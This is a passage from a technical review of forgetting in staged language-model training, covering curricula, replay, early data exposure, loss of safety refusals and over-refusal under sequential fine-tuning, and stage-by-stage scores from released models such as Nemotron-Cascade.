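Even the fading was unnecessary, since all five models in each of two groups trained on a constant 15%/85% mixture also learned both rules, although more slowly. An uneven mixture seems to help because the model learns one rule first and then has to learn when that rule fails. A developer could get much of this benefit without training in stages.

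The researchers then trained the successful models to refuse one of the two tasks, with ordinary examples of the other task making up 10% of the data. Models that had trained on a fading mixture rarely refused the wrong task. Models that had trained on an even mixture often refused it early in the refusal training, then recovered. This may be because both tasks depended on the same part of the network in the even-mixture models. Disabling attention in the second layer damaged both tasks in those models. In the fading-mixture models, it reduced copy-first accuracy to about 2% but left copy-last accuracy at 99%.

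A second experiment used a made-up language with rules such as "anyone called Bob is a builder". The share of rule-breaking sentences rose from 5% to 80% for one group of models and stayed at 40% for the other, with the same total. After fine-tuning on correct sentences, both groups wrote almost entirely correct text, but the first group broke rules less often on prompts designed to trigger them. Both experiments used very small networks, and Bruijns and colleagues say it is unclear whether large models with many overlapping tasks would behave the same way.

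### Several subjects with reinforcement learning

At a more realistic scale, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, used GRPO to train a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion weights on maths, science, logic and other puzzles, with 5,000 problems per subject. They retested the model on earlier subjects after training it on later ones. The table shows the model's accuracy on each subject after both stages minus the accuracy of a model trained on that subject alone, in percentage points.

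| Order | Subject trained first | Subject trained second |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, science | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| Science, maths | −12.9 | −5.0 |
| Logic, science | −5.1 | −0.2 |
| Science, logic | −0.8 | −7.6 |
| Logic, maths | −2.1 | +0.1 |
| Maths, logic | −0.6 | −0.3 |

Losses in the first column are forgetting, while those in the second mean the earlier stage made the later subject harder to learn. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found both effects with general chat and maths, and calls the second rigidity.

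The large loss in science may be partly due to answer format. Accuracy on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, fell from 38.3% to 25.4%, which is about the level of random guessing. The model began at only about 10%, presumably because it often failed to give a usable answer. Maths training would give it little practice at choosing between options.

With three subjects, Yang, Wang and colleagues report the best and worst orders by average accuracy. The averages below follow from their scores.

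| Training | Maths | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each subject | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| Logic, then maths, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 69.3 |
| Science, then maths, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |

The model trained in the worst order scored 13 points below the one trained in the best order, and the model trained on mixed data beat both. The worst-order model did badly even on logic, the last subject it trained on, which suggests that much of its shortfall came from failing to learn rather than forgetting. The mixed model's lead over the best order comes mostly from logic, where the scores are hard to compare. A logic-only model scored 97.7% in the training logs but 88.1% in the final comparison.

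Other RL studies disagree about how much mixing subjects hurts performance. In *One Step, One Lead* (2026), a model trained on four subjects together did clearly worse than separate single-subject models in maths, chat and instruction following, and slightly worse in code. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found little interference between subjects, and that reasoning-heavy subjects helped each other. Comparing a mixed model with separate models shows how much it could improve, but doesn't show that training one model on the subjects in sequence would do better.

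### When stages help

Training in stages should help most when the first family teaches a skill that the second needs. Yang, Wu and colleagues give a simple argument for this for their bowl-shaped losses. Gradient descent needs on the order of κ log(D/ε) steps. Here D is the distance from the starting point to the lowest point, ε is the error allowed at the end, and κ measures how much the loss's curvature varies between directions.

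Suppose κ is 100 for the hard problem and 10 for the easy one, both lowest points are a distance of 1 from the start, and the allowed error is 0.01. Training directly on the hard problem takes about 460 steps. If the easy stage stops within 0.05 of its lowest point and the two lowest points are 0.1 apart, the two stages together take about 300 steps. If the points are 0.8 apart, the two stages take about 475, which is slower than training directly. The saving is greatest when the lowest points coincide, and in that case moving to the hard problem doesn't require any forgetting. This contradicts the paper's argument that faster learning requires the lowest points to differ, which would make some forgetting unavoidable.

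The planning results only partly fit this argument. Code requires the same procedure as graphs, so a shared procedure wasn't enough. Learning the first stage well may not be enough either. In separate experiments, Lin and colleagues trained models on code versions of maths and physics problems, and after 20 steps the models solved 58.5% of the maths problems and 59.5% of the physics problems. With code first, accuracy on maths in words rose from 38.5% to 43.5%, but accuracy on physics went from 55.5% to 55.0%. With 200 test questions for each subject, even the gain in maths could be due to chance.

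Training in stages has better support when the target is slow to learn. The largest gain in the planning study was on code, where accuracy was 37.3% after 80 steps on code alone and 78.7% when graphs replaced code for the first 40 steps. An Olmo 2 model with 7 billion weights, which scored 61.3% after training on words alone, gained only 1.8 points from starting with graphs. The ring puzzles also support this, since size 7 was almost impossible to learn without smaller sizes. By contrast, the models trained on the maths levels could already solve most of the problems, so they had little to gain.

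A short training budget should also favour stages, because slower methods have less time to catch up. Training on words alone raised planning accuracy by 16 points between steps 40 and 80, so the staged model's lead might have shrunk in a longer run. Wu and colleagues saw such a lead shrink with image classifiers. On the copying task, however, more time would probably not have been enough, because most models trained on the even mixture were still failing after 120 passes, even as their training loss kept falling.

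Finally, training in stages suits a narrow goal. In the RL study with three subjects, the best order scored 3.6 points higher in maths than mixing the subjects did, but 3.3 lower in science and 8.1 lower in logic. With science and logic weighted equally, that order would give better coverage only if maths made up more than about 62% of the intended use.

### When stages reduce coverage

The ring puzzles are the clearest test of what happens when training never returns to earlier data, because the growing pool and the one-size-at-a-time schedule used the same sizes in the same order. Only training on one size at a time made the model forget the small puzzles. The result from the partly mixed schedule for linear and quadratic functions supports the same conclusion. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a similar design for a large model, with reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks in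 every RL stage, in proportions that change between stages.

Not returning to old data doesn't always cause a loss, though, and the risk depends on what the model trains on next. Maths accuracy rose slightly after a stage of science, and logic accuracy fell by less than a point after stages of both maths and science.

Distance between families is a poor guide to that risk. The distance between maths and science is the same in either order, but science lost 12.9 points when maths followed it, while maths lost nothing in the reverse order. Logic gained little from training on other subjects, which suggests that it is unlike them, yet its score didn't change after a stage of puzzles. This fits the linear theory, in which completely unrelated tasks don't interfere with each other.

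Conflict between subjects is a more convincing cause of forgetting. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes RL on one subject after another, argues that forgetting is likely when two subjects have similar prompts but reward different behaviour, such as short answers in one and detailed reasoning in the other. In the copying task, which tests a related case, models could still learn both behaviours when the prompt showed which one applied. Even then, models that had learned both in the same part of the network were more likely to refuse the wrong task.

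The effect of a long last stage is harder to judge, because most of these experiments kept its length fixed. The number of steps can't be the whole explanation, because the maths curricula ended with up to 2,304 problems at the hardest level, but their learning rates were so low that little changed. The content of the last stage also matters. The fading-mixture models spent the final quarter of training on an even mixture of both rules, and all 100 could still apply both at the end.

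## Experiments on replaying old data and introducing later data early

In the ring-puzzle experiment, the model forgot the small sizes only when later stages left them out. Replay avoids this by mixing some old data into each new stage. Developers who control pretraining can also introduce some of the later data before the stage that concentrates on it. Experiments have tested how much of an earlier ability each approach preserves, and in some of them replaying old data also helped the model learn the new task.

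### How replay changes the objective

A stage on one new family follows the gradient of only that family's term in the coverage sum. If a fraction ρ of the examples comes from old data, the average update follows

(1 − ρ)∇L_new(θ) + ρ∇L_old(θ).

When ρ equals the old data's weight in the coverage sum, this is the gradient of the whole objective, and the stage is equivalent to mixed training. Developers usually choose a much smaller ρ. The old data's term is small at first, because the model already does well on that data, but it grows as the model starts to forget.

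Replaying a small share of old data can be enough to prevent forgetting if some setting of the weights fits both old and new data. In the linear example with two weights, replaying task 1 in 10% of the examples leads to the same joint solution as an even mixture, but takes about three times as many steps. If the old and new data conflict, the share of old data determines how closely the model fits each task. When the same input has target 0 in the old task and 1 in the new one, a model trained with 10% replay predicts 0.9, which gives a squared error of 0.81 on the old task and 0.01 on the new one.

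*Continual Memorization of Factoids in Large Language Models* (Chen, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1995 paper by Robins as an early example of replay, which Robins called rehearsal. Robins also studied pseudorehearsal, in which the network labels random inputs before the new training begins and then uses these labeled inputs in place of the old data. Other methods, such as Elastic Weight Consolidation (2017), limit changes to the weights instead of revisiting data.

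*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* (Reynolds, 2025) tested how small the share of old data can be. Reynolds fine-tuned Flan-T5-Base, a 250-million-weight model, on linear equations and tested it on language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Inference accuracy fell from 81.0% to 16.5% when the model trained only on equations. It was 83.8% when inference examples made up 6.2% of the training data and 86.2% when they made up half.

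With three possible labels, random guessing would score about 33%, so the model trained only on equations had probably stopped giving usable labels. The 6.2% share was still about 26,000 inference examples in each of three passes, so a small share isn't necessarily a small amount of data. Accuracy on the equations was about 12% with every mixture, against 3.1% before training. Replay therefore hardly lowered accuracy on the new task, but the model did poorly on that task in every run, and Reynolds ran each mixture only once.

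### When old data helps the new task

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can lower the loss on the new task, even though it takes up training steps that could have gone to that task. They pretrained a model with 150 million weights on C4, a large collection of filtered web text, then fine-tuned it on 4 million tokens of either maths pages, code, or Flan, a collection of instruction-following tasks.

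Every run used 4 billion tokens in total, so adding replay to fine-tuning shortened pretraining. The replayed text came from C4 documents the model had not yet seen. Kotha and Liang also tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for the baseline without replay.

Data efficiency measures the gain from replay as the factor by which the baseline's target data would have to grow to reach the same loss. With the best amount of replay, data efficiency was 1.87 for Flan, so the baseline would have needed about 7.5 million Flan tokens to match the loss that replay reached with 4 million.

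They repeated the experiment as mid-training, in which the model sees the target data at the end of pretraining and a single learning-rate schedule covers the whole run. The learning rate stayed constant for most of the run and fell steeply over the last 10%. They also tried moving some of the target data into the first stage. The gains in the table are relative to a run of the same type with no replay and all the target data at the end.

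| Target data | Replay in fine-tuning | Replay in mid-training | Mid-training, best schedule with replay or early target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan | 1.87× | 2.06× | 4.80× |
| Maths | 1.49× | 1.85× | 2.49× |
| Code | 1.09× | 1.53× | 1.53× |

(A figure caption in the paper gives 1.87 and 2.06 as the results for maths, but the detailed results give them for Flan.)

The learning-rate schedule had a larger effect than replay. On Flan, the mid-training baseline without replay was 2.77 times as data-efficient as ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 6.37 times on maths and 9.92 times on code. Replay helped less when the model had seen some of the target data earlier, and it did not help at all when three-quarters of the code was in the first stage.

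Kotha and Liang suggest two explanations. One is that the loss jumps during the first few steps of fine-tuning and the model spends part of the stage recovering. Replay makes the change in data less abrupt and lengthens the stage, which gives the model more time to recover.

Kotha and Liang's other explanation is overfitting, which they illustrate with a linear model that has 400 weights and learns a new task from fewer than 400 noisy examples. The model fits the noise, and adding examples from the old task reduces this because the two tasks have similar solutions. Penalizing movement away from the old solution worked better than replay in the linear model. But in the language model, weight decay, the nearest standard equivalent, helped less than replay. They present both explanations as hypotheses.

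They also tested larger models. When they fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights to navigate websites, replaying general instruction data raised accuracy by up to 4.5%, from 32.86% without replay. Replaying general text raised accuracy on questions in Basque by up to 2%. The runs with replay added old data to a fixed amount of new data, so they also had more training steps.

The study is good evidence that replay can help a model learn from scarce data, but it measures success only on the target task, so it doesn't show how much general ability the replay preserved.

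### When a sample can't stand in for the rest

Replay usually includes only a sample of the old data, which works if training on the sample also preserves what the model learned from the rest. This is true of algebra problems, but much less so of unrelated facts such as different people's birthdays.

Chen, Geng and colleagues tested this with isolated facts. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 2,000 facts until it knew them all, trained it on other data, and then tested it on the original facts. One set of facts paired random eight-character codes. Two others came from PopQA and TriviaQA, collections of factual questions, and included only questions the model could not already answer.

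The experiments compared two remedies. One replayed 10% of the original facts during the second stage. The other, called REMIX, mixed random word sequences into the first stage and general text into the second, with no original facts in the second stage. The table shows accuracy on the original facts, averaged over either three second-stage datasets of other facts or five of chat, code and maths. Each remedy has its own baseline because the two sets of runs gave different results even without a remedy.

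| Original facts | Second stage | No replay | 10% replay | No mixing | REMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random codes | Other facts | 17.9 | 41.6 | 17.8 | 67.4 |
| PopQA | Other facts | 52.9 | 64.8 | 46.0 | 85.7 |
| TriviaQA | Other facts | 44.3 | 57.8 | 37.8 | 88.4 |
| Random codes | Chat, code, maths | 40.1 | 83.9 | 38.9 | 60.8 |
| PopQA | Chat, code, maths | 64.9 | 96.0 | 58.4 | 73.8 |
| TriviaQA | Chat, code, maths | 71.4 | 94.4 | 57.9 | 62.0 |

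Replay did poorly only when the second stage taught other facts. In the worst case, accuracy on the random codes was 13.2% with replay. The test included the replayed codes, which could account for up to 10 of those percentage points. When the second stage taught chat, code or maths, replay worked very well and beat REMIX on all three sets.

These results fit the distinction between losing a fact and losing the ability to use it. Replaying 200 codes can't teach the model the other 1,800, so the high accuracy after training on chat, code and maths means most of the codes were still in the weights. Replay probably preserved the model's ability to answer that kind of question. Training on other facts may have overwritten more of the original associations, which replaying a sample could not restore.

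It is less clear why unrelated data helps. Chen, Geng and colleagues decoded the model's internal activations and found that when mixing worked, correct answers appeared in earlier layers and in more layers. They suggest that this protects the facts from later training. They also suggest that general text in the second stage changes the direction of the updates so that they interfere less with the facts. Their derivation treats each stage as a single gradient step, so it is only a rough guide to long stages.

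REMIX's results also depended on which data was mixed into which stage. When the second stage taught other facts, mixing general text into that stage alone raised average accuracy on TriviaQA from 39.8% to 90.6%, but mixing it into the first stage alone lowered accuracy to 8.8%. (These averages include a fourth second-stage dataset, of new TriviaQA questions.) On a Mistral model, REMIX greatly improved memory of the random codes but slightly reduced average accuracy on TriviaQA when the second stage taught other facts.

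Part of REMIX's advantage over 10% replay may come from training on much more data. In each stage, REMIX added data equal to twice the stage's training data.

General text didn't reliably protect facts that the model had known before any fine-tuning, either. Mixing it into a stage of chat training lowered accuracy on familiar PopQA questions from 46.9% to 15.8%. Mixing it into a stage that taught other facts, from the LAMA dataset, raised accuracy on the same questions from 27.3% to 56.0%. Developers therefore can't safely use unrelated text as a general substitute for the data they want the model to remember.

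### Putting later data into pretraining

Replay brings old data into a later stage. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether a model forgets less if it is trained on some of a data family before the stage devoted to that family, or even on all of it. They pretrained models on C4, post-trained them on a target family, and then fine-tuned them on something else. In one version, the target was text about music and the last stage used text about chemistry. Early exposure meant mixing some or all of the music text into pretraining.

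The main experiments pretrained models with 135 million weights on about 10 billion tokens. The music dataset had 30, 150 or 300 million tokens and was included at most once in pretraining, so it made up at most about 0.3% to 3% of the pretraining data, depending on its size. Post-training then continued until the loss on music stopped improving.

Early exposure to the music data made almost no difference to the loss on music immediately after post-training. But after further fine-tuning on chemistry, models that had seen more of the music data early had a lower loss on music.

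These models were also trained on the music data more times in total. To check whether timing mattered by itself, Feng and colleagues ran another experiment in which each model was trained on the music data once, divided between pretraining and post-training. Moving more of the data into pretraining made the model worse at music after post-training but better at music after the later training on chemistry. They conclude that the best split lies between the extremes, although they also report that retention kept improving as more data moved into pretraining. An intermediate split makes sense for a developer who cares about performance both before and after the chemistry training.

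Early exposure improved the trade-off between old and new tasks in all four combinations of data that Feng and colleagues tried with the small models. The results were more mixed for models with 1 billion weights. Early exposure helped with music retention and with a modern instruction-tuning dataset. In the Flan experiment, it didn't noticeably improve retention of Flan, but it preserved more of the model's performance on general web text.

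They also tried replaying web text as 1% of the post-training data. This further improved the smaller models' retention after the last stage. In the larger models, replay alone did little for retention of the post-training task, even at 10%, but it helped preserve performance on web text.

Feng and colleagues explain the effect of early exposure with a two-layer linear network in which the strength of each feature is the product of two weights, u and v. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so a feature never starts to grow if both are zero.

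Pretraining on web text alone leaves features that only music uses close to zero. Post-training on music must then change features that other text also uses, and chemistry training changes those shared features again. Including a little music in pretraining moves the music features away from zero. Post-training can then strengthen them, and chemistry training leaves them unchanged because chemistry inputs don't activate them. This is similar to French's argument about overlap. However, the theory assumes that the last task doesn't use the specialised features, and real tasks may use them.

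Feng and colleagues found results consistent with this in a public Olmo 2 model with 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version on chemistry and measured how much its loss rose on 50,000 examples from its earlier fine-tuning. The rise was about four times smaller for examples that the base model had already predicted well, even among examples on which the instruction-tuned model had the same loss. They didn't control the model's pretraining data, so the result is only a correlation.

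According to Feng and colleagues, earlier work had shown that putting target data into pretraining can also improve performance right after fine-tuning. This means repeating the data many times. For example, a dataset of 300 million tokens must repeat about 33 times to make up 5% of a run of 200 billion tokens. The repetition can still help, but the model eventually overfits, so the best share of target data shrinks as pretraining gets longer.

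Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, compared adding specialised data to general text with switching entirely to specialised data. They trained Pythia models on 128 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on Python code or school maths. The table shows losses (lower is better) after fine-tuning for models with 160 million weights, averaged over five seeds.

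| Before fine-tuning | Code | Web text after code | Maths | Web text after maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 2.382 | 5.247 | 1.188 | 5.339 |
| Web text with 20% code or 12% maths | 2.205 | 5.104 | 1.139 | 5.198 |
| Switch to only code or only maths | 2.283 | 5.373 | 1.180 | 5.364 |

The mixture did best on both the new task and web text, with only about half as much code as the complete switch (roughly 23 billion tokens against 45 billion). But the mixture also began much earlier, after 12.6 billion tokens rather than 83 billion, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of mixing from that of starting early.

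Liu and colleagues kept the share of code at 20% and varied only when it was introduced. Starting at about 12 billion tokens gave a loss of 2.205 on code, while starting at 105 billion gave 2.374, hardly better than using no code at all. They conclude that timing matters more than the share, but starting earlier at a fixed share also means training on more code in total.

Early data helped most when it matched the later task, whether that was code or maths, while general instruction data did little for either. Early data didn't always protect general ability. Among models with 410 million weights, those trained on maths early had a higher loss on web text after maths fine-tuning (5.038) than those that were not (4.937).

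### Safety training as an earlier family

Developers often train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, and other people may then fine-tune it for their own purposes. In terms of forgetting, the safety data is an earlier family of data that the later training leaves out.

In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Llama 2 base model with 7 billion weights on one safety task and one capability task, in both orders. They paired each of three safety tasks with each of three capability tasks, which tested science or common sense, and used the same number of examples for each task. Over the nine pairs, safety scores fell by an average of 17.9 points when safety came first, compared with 3.8 points for capability scores when capability came first. Safety lost more in every pair, although its losses ranged from 0.8 to 46.9 points.

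Curvature may be part of the explanation, because moving the weights raised the loss more steeply after training on two of the safety tasks than after training on the capability tasks. A lower learning rate in the second stage also reduced forgetting. But in two of the three safety tasks, the model had to identify toxic statements or avoid biased answers, so these results provide little evidence about refusing harmful requests.

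Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested refusals over longer sequences. They used LoRA to train instruction-tuned Mistral and Llama 3 models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on science questions, summaries in German and code. Each task had 5,000 examples, none meant to make the model less safe. They then gave the models 240 harmful requests and used another model to judge whether each answer was harmful.

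All six orders made both models less safe. On average, harmful compliance rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. The increase depended strongly on which task came last. Each figure in the first three rows below is the average for the two orders that end with that row's task.

| Last task | Mistral, harmful compliance | Llama, harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 75.4% | 47.7% |
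| German summaries | 68.1% | 30.8% |
| Code | 62.5% | 22.1% |
| Original model | 52.1% | 5.8% |

When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one task order with three seeds, the standard deviation was 1.3 points for Mistral and 2.5 for Llama, so chance is unlikely to explain all of these differences. The harm from the science questions varied with their position in the sequence. As Llama's first task, they raised harmful compliance to only 10.4%.

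One experiment tested which kind of replay preserves safety by adding the same 500 examples to every stage, about 9% of the data. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request that looked suspicious with a helpful answer. The model was trained on these examples through ordinary supervised training on the supplied answers, through training to match the original model's logits (the scores from which it computes the probability of each next token), or through both.

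The comparison also included two tests of over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. XSTest contains harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones, and OR-Bench-hard contains harmless requests that look especially suspicious. All figures are percentages, and those for the fine-tuned models are averages over three task orders.

| Model and method | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-hard | Over-refusal, XSTest |
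|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1 | 13.0 | 4.8 |
| Mistral, no replay | 69.6 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Mistral, safe answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 28.0 |
| Mistral, matching the original | 46.7 | 18.1 | 7.9 |
| Mistral, both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 17.3 |
| Llama, original | 5.8 | 72.4 | 4.8 |
| Llama, no replay | 38.3 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| Llama, safe answers | 1.2 | 77.2 | 24.9 |
| Llama, matching the original | 4.9 | 74.9 | 4.5 |
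| Llama, both | 1.4 | 72.3 | 10.5 |

Fine-tuning without replay made both models refuse harmful and harmless requests less often. Llama's over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard fell from 72.4% to 11.1%. Testing only harmless requests would have made this general drop in refusals look like an improvement.

Matching the original model preserved its behaviour best, including its faults. This worked well for Llama, which already rarely complied with harmful requests. Mistral still complied with almost half of them because the original Mistral had too. The method keeps the output distribution close to the original on safety-related prompts, which is more direct than using KL divergence on new-task prompts to predict forgetting.

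Training on safe answers made Mistral refuse far more harmful requests than the original model had, but it also made Mistral refuse about two-thirds of the harmless OR-Bench-hard requests. Combining the methods reduced over-refusal, but for Mistral it also reversed some of the improvement on harmful requests. Which method is better depends on how safe the original model was and how bad it is to refuse a harmless request.

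Replay did not noticeably reduce performance on the three tasks. Mistral's average code score, for example, was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method. Replay also slightly reduced forgetting of the earlier tasks, which averaged at most 1.2 points with replay and up to 2.3 without it. A developer who tested only these tasks would have missed both the loss of safety and the rise in over-refusal.

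Checking the model's internal representation of refusal would not have been enough either. Earlier research had identified a direction in a model's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests. In Mistral, this direction's cosine similarity to the original was 0.976 when training matched the original model, but only 0.718 after training on safe answers. Yet the model trained on safe answers was much less likely to comply with harmful requests.

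Single runs on a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights, using one task order, showed the same contrast between the two kinds of replay. Harmful compliance rose from 2.1% to 15.4% without replay, stayed at 2.1% when replay trained the model to match the original model, and fell to 1.2% when replay used safe answers. None of these tests used prompts optimised to bypass refusals, so they don't show whether replay would preserve safety against a determined attacker.

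For two of the Mistral orders, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried both kinds of replay with the 500 replayed examples split evenly between harmful and harmless requests. Compared with the 70/30 split, over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard fell by 11 to 15 points, while harmful compliance rose by 1 to 6 points.

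## What is reported about the training of released models

Developers train the models they release in stages, on far more data than most experiments use. They usually start with pretraining, then move to mid-training, which uses a larger share of high-quality or specialised data, then SFT on following instructions, then RL. Many of these models are public, and some developers publish scores measured between stages, so outsiders can look for forgetting at a realistic scale.

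A training stage sometimes restarts from the pretrained model instead of continuing from the previous stage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes four steps in the training of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model: SFT on more than 100,000 reasoning examples, RL on reasoning problems, SFT on about 800,000 examples, and RL on a mixture of reasoning problems and general requests. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the second SFT step restarted from the pretrained model, with about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. The first two steps therefore supplied training data for the final model but not its weights, so any damage they did to general abilities didn't carry over directly.

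### Nearly 30 models, before and after

Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 released models with the checkpoints they were trained from, using 12 public benchmarks with close to 100 subtests, plus six sets of maths problems. They ran each test at least three times. For each pair, they counted the answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and corrected both counts for guessing as described earlier. The correction subtracts the same amount from both counts, so the difference between them still equals the change in accuracy, unless one count reaches zero.

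The table shows the results as percentages of all questions. The study calls forgetting below 10% low and forgetting above 20% high.

| Training | Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5 Coder, 3–32 billion weights | 6.4–8.0 | 4.2–6.2 |
| More pretraining, on maths | Qwen2.5 Math, 7 billion | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, 3–32 billion | 6.7–8.5 | 8.2–11.0 |
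| | Qwen2.5 Coder, 3–32 billion | 8.4–13.0 | 7.4–9.3 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | QwQ, 32 billion | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| | Qwen trained on R1's answers, 7 and 32 billion | 6.0–8.7 | 10.0–14.3 |
| | Llama trained on R1's answers, 8 billion | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| | Qwen2.5 Math Instruct, 7 billion | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning, small dataset, from an instruction-tuned model | s1.1 and LIMO, 7–32 billion | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |

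Most of these losses are much smaller than those in experiments that fine-tune a model on one task after another. The gains were largest in maths and logic. Instruction tuning corrected the answers to 16–19% of the multiple-choice maths questions for the Qwen2.5 and Llama models. Reasoning training from a base model corrected the answers to about half of the free-form maths problems, except in Qwen2.5 Math Instruct. Harmon and colleagues think many of the gains from instruction tuning come from better use of knowledge already in the models.

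Forgetting was highest in the categories the study calls culture and knowledge. After instruction tuning, Llama forgot 25.3% of the culture questions and 20.6% of the knowledge questions. The Qwen2.5 models forgot 12–17% for culture and 7–23% for knowledge. These labels are broader than the tests they cover. Culture consists of two subtests, on sports and film recommendations, and knowledge includes counting objects and understanding short stories. The researchers also grouped subtests with similar trends, which would tend to widen the differences between categories.

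Larger models generally forgot less. After the correction for guessing, the smallest Qwen2.5 model could no longer answer 17% of the questions it had answered correctly before instruction tuning, compared with 9% for the largest. The exceptions were culture, where the loss was about a fifth for both models, and knowledge, where it rose from 14% for the smallest to 22% for the largest.

Further reasoning training of instruction-tuned models gave more varied results. Four of the models in the study started from the same Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights:

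| Model | Training data | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | Small set of reasoning examples | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| OpenThinker | Large, mixed | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| OpenThinker3 | Large, mixed | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Nemotron code reasoning | Large, code only | 17.7 | 6.7 |

Harmon and colleagues conclude that narrow data causes more forgetting than mixed data, and that data composition matters more than the choice between SFT and RL. The first conclusion fits the table, although the models also differ in other ways. The second has less support, because the study includes few RL models and one of them, Intellect-2, hardly changed (1.3% lost and 1.4% gained). The study therefore doesn't contradict the controlled experiments in which RL caused less forgetting.

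Some of the measured loss again came from the form of the answers. Code reasoning models sometimes gave a number when the test asked for an option letter, and Qwen2.5 Math Instruct sometimes produced random text in several languages. When the researchers used another language model to extract the answers from the responses, the most extreme results became milder, but the overall trends stayed the same.

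They also tested whether merging could recover what a model had lost in training, using a weighted average of its weights from before and after. Merging gave small overall gains with OpenThinker. With Qwen2.5 Coder, the merged model lost more answers than it gained in seven of eight comparisons. With OpenThinker3, the merged model often repeated words or phrases and never reached an answer.

The distance between the two checkpoints may explain this. Training had changed Coder's weights by 87% of their original size and OpenThinker3's by about 20%, but OpenThinker's by only 1.8%. The study merged only two checkpoints at a time, whereas earlier work often merged eight or more, so its results don't rule out merging as a remedy.

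### Reinforcement learning on one domain after another

*Nemotron-Cascade*, a report from the chip company NVIDIA, gives scores after every training stage, not just before and after training, so readers can see which stage caused a loss. The developers started from Qwen3 base models and applied SFT on a broad mixture of data, then five stages of RL. The first was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the answers. The other four covered following precise instructions, maths, competitive programming and repairing software.

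The table tracks the scores of the model with 8 billion weights on ArenaHard (open-ended requests), IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit), AIME 2025 (competition maths), LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) and SWE-bench Verified (software repair).

| After | Open-ended requests | Instructions | Maths | Programming | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 | 26.1 |
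| RLHF | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 28.2 |
| Instruction RL | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 | 28.3 |
| Maths RL | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Programming RL | 87.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 31.6 |
| Software RL | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 | 37.2 |

Mean forgetting over the first four RL domains was 1.15 points by the accuracy-matrix measure. The developers attribute most of the small changes in the later stages to variation between tests and the choice of checkpoint.

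The only large loss was in instruction following, which fell by 20.7 points during RLHF. A similar model trained only to reason before answering lost 20.8 points, and a version with 14 billion weights fell from 69.8 to 56.2. The developers attribute the losses to RLHF prompts that resembled those in the test and a reward that favoured qualities people like over strict obedience to constraints. This conflict between two families of data arose even though the training was on-policy.

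The next stage raised the score above its earlier level, but it trained the model directly on instructions for about 3,000 steps, so the recovery doesn't show that the original skill had survived.

Instruction training could do damage in the other direction. A program that checks only the word limit gives full marks to a badly written summary, and early experiments with this kind of reward made answers to open-ended requests worse. For the models that always reason first, the developers changed the reward to

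1 + sigmoid(z) if the answer meets the constraints, and 0 otherwise,

where z is the reward model's score, standardised within the group of sampled answers. The sigmoid squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1. Among answers that obey the instructions, the better-written ones now earn more. This keeps the earlier objective in the later stage without replaying the earlier data. The score on open-ended requests still fell, from 89.9 to 86.3 in the smaller of these models.

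The report mentions several other trials, mostly without figures. Putting instruction training before RLHF gave "much worse results". Moving straight from RLHF to maths training, without instruction training in between, made little difference. Leaving maths prompts in the RLHF stage lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%, which the developers attribute to unreliable rewards for maths.

None of the stage-by-stage scores come from a model trained with RL on all five domains together, so they can't show whether training on the domains in sequence worked better than mixing them. The developers chose a sequence partly for practical reasons. Checking a maths answer takes far less time than running a program, so in a mixed batch the maths results have to wait for the programs to finish. Separate stages also let the developers choose different settings for each domain.

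The report includes one test of combining two kinds of behaviour. One model with 8 billion weights learned both to answer immediately and to reason first, with a tag in the prompt to choose between them. Another learned only to reason first. After all the training stages, the combined model scored 80.1 on AIME 2025 and 71.1 on LiveCodeBench, while the reasoning-only model scored 81.4 and 71.4. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that marking the convention in the prompt removes a conflict.

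### Combining specialists

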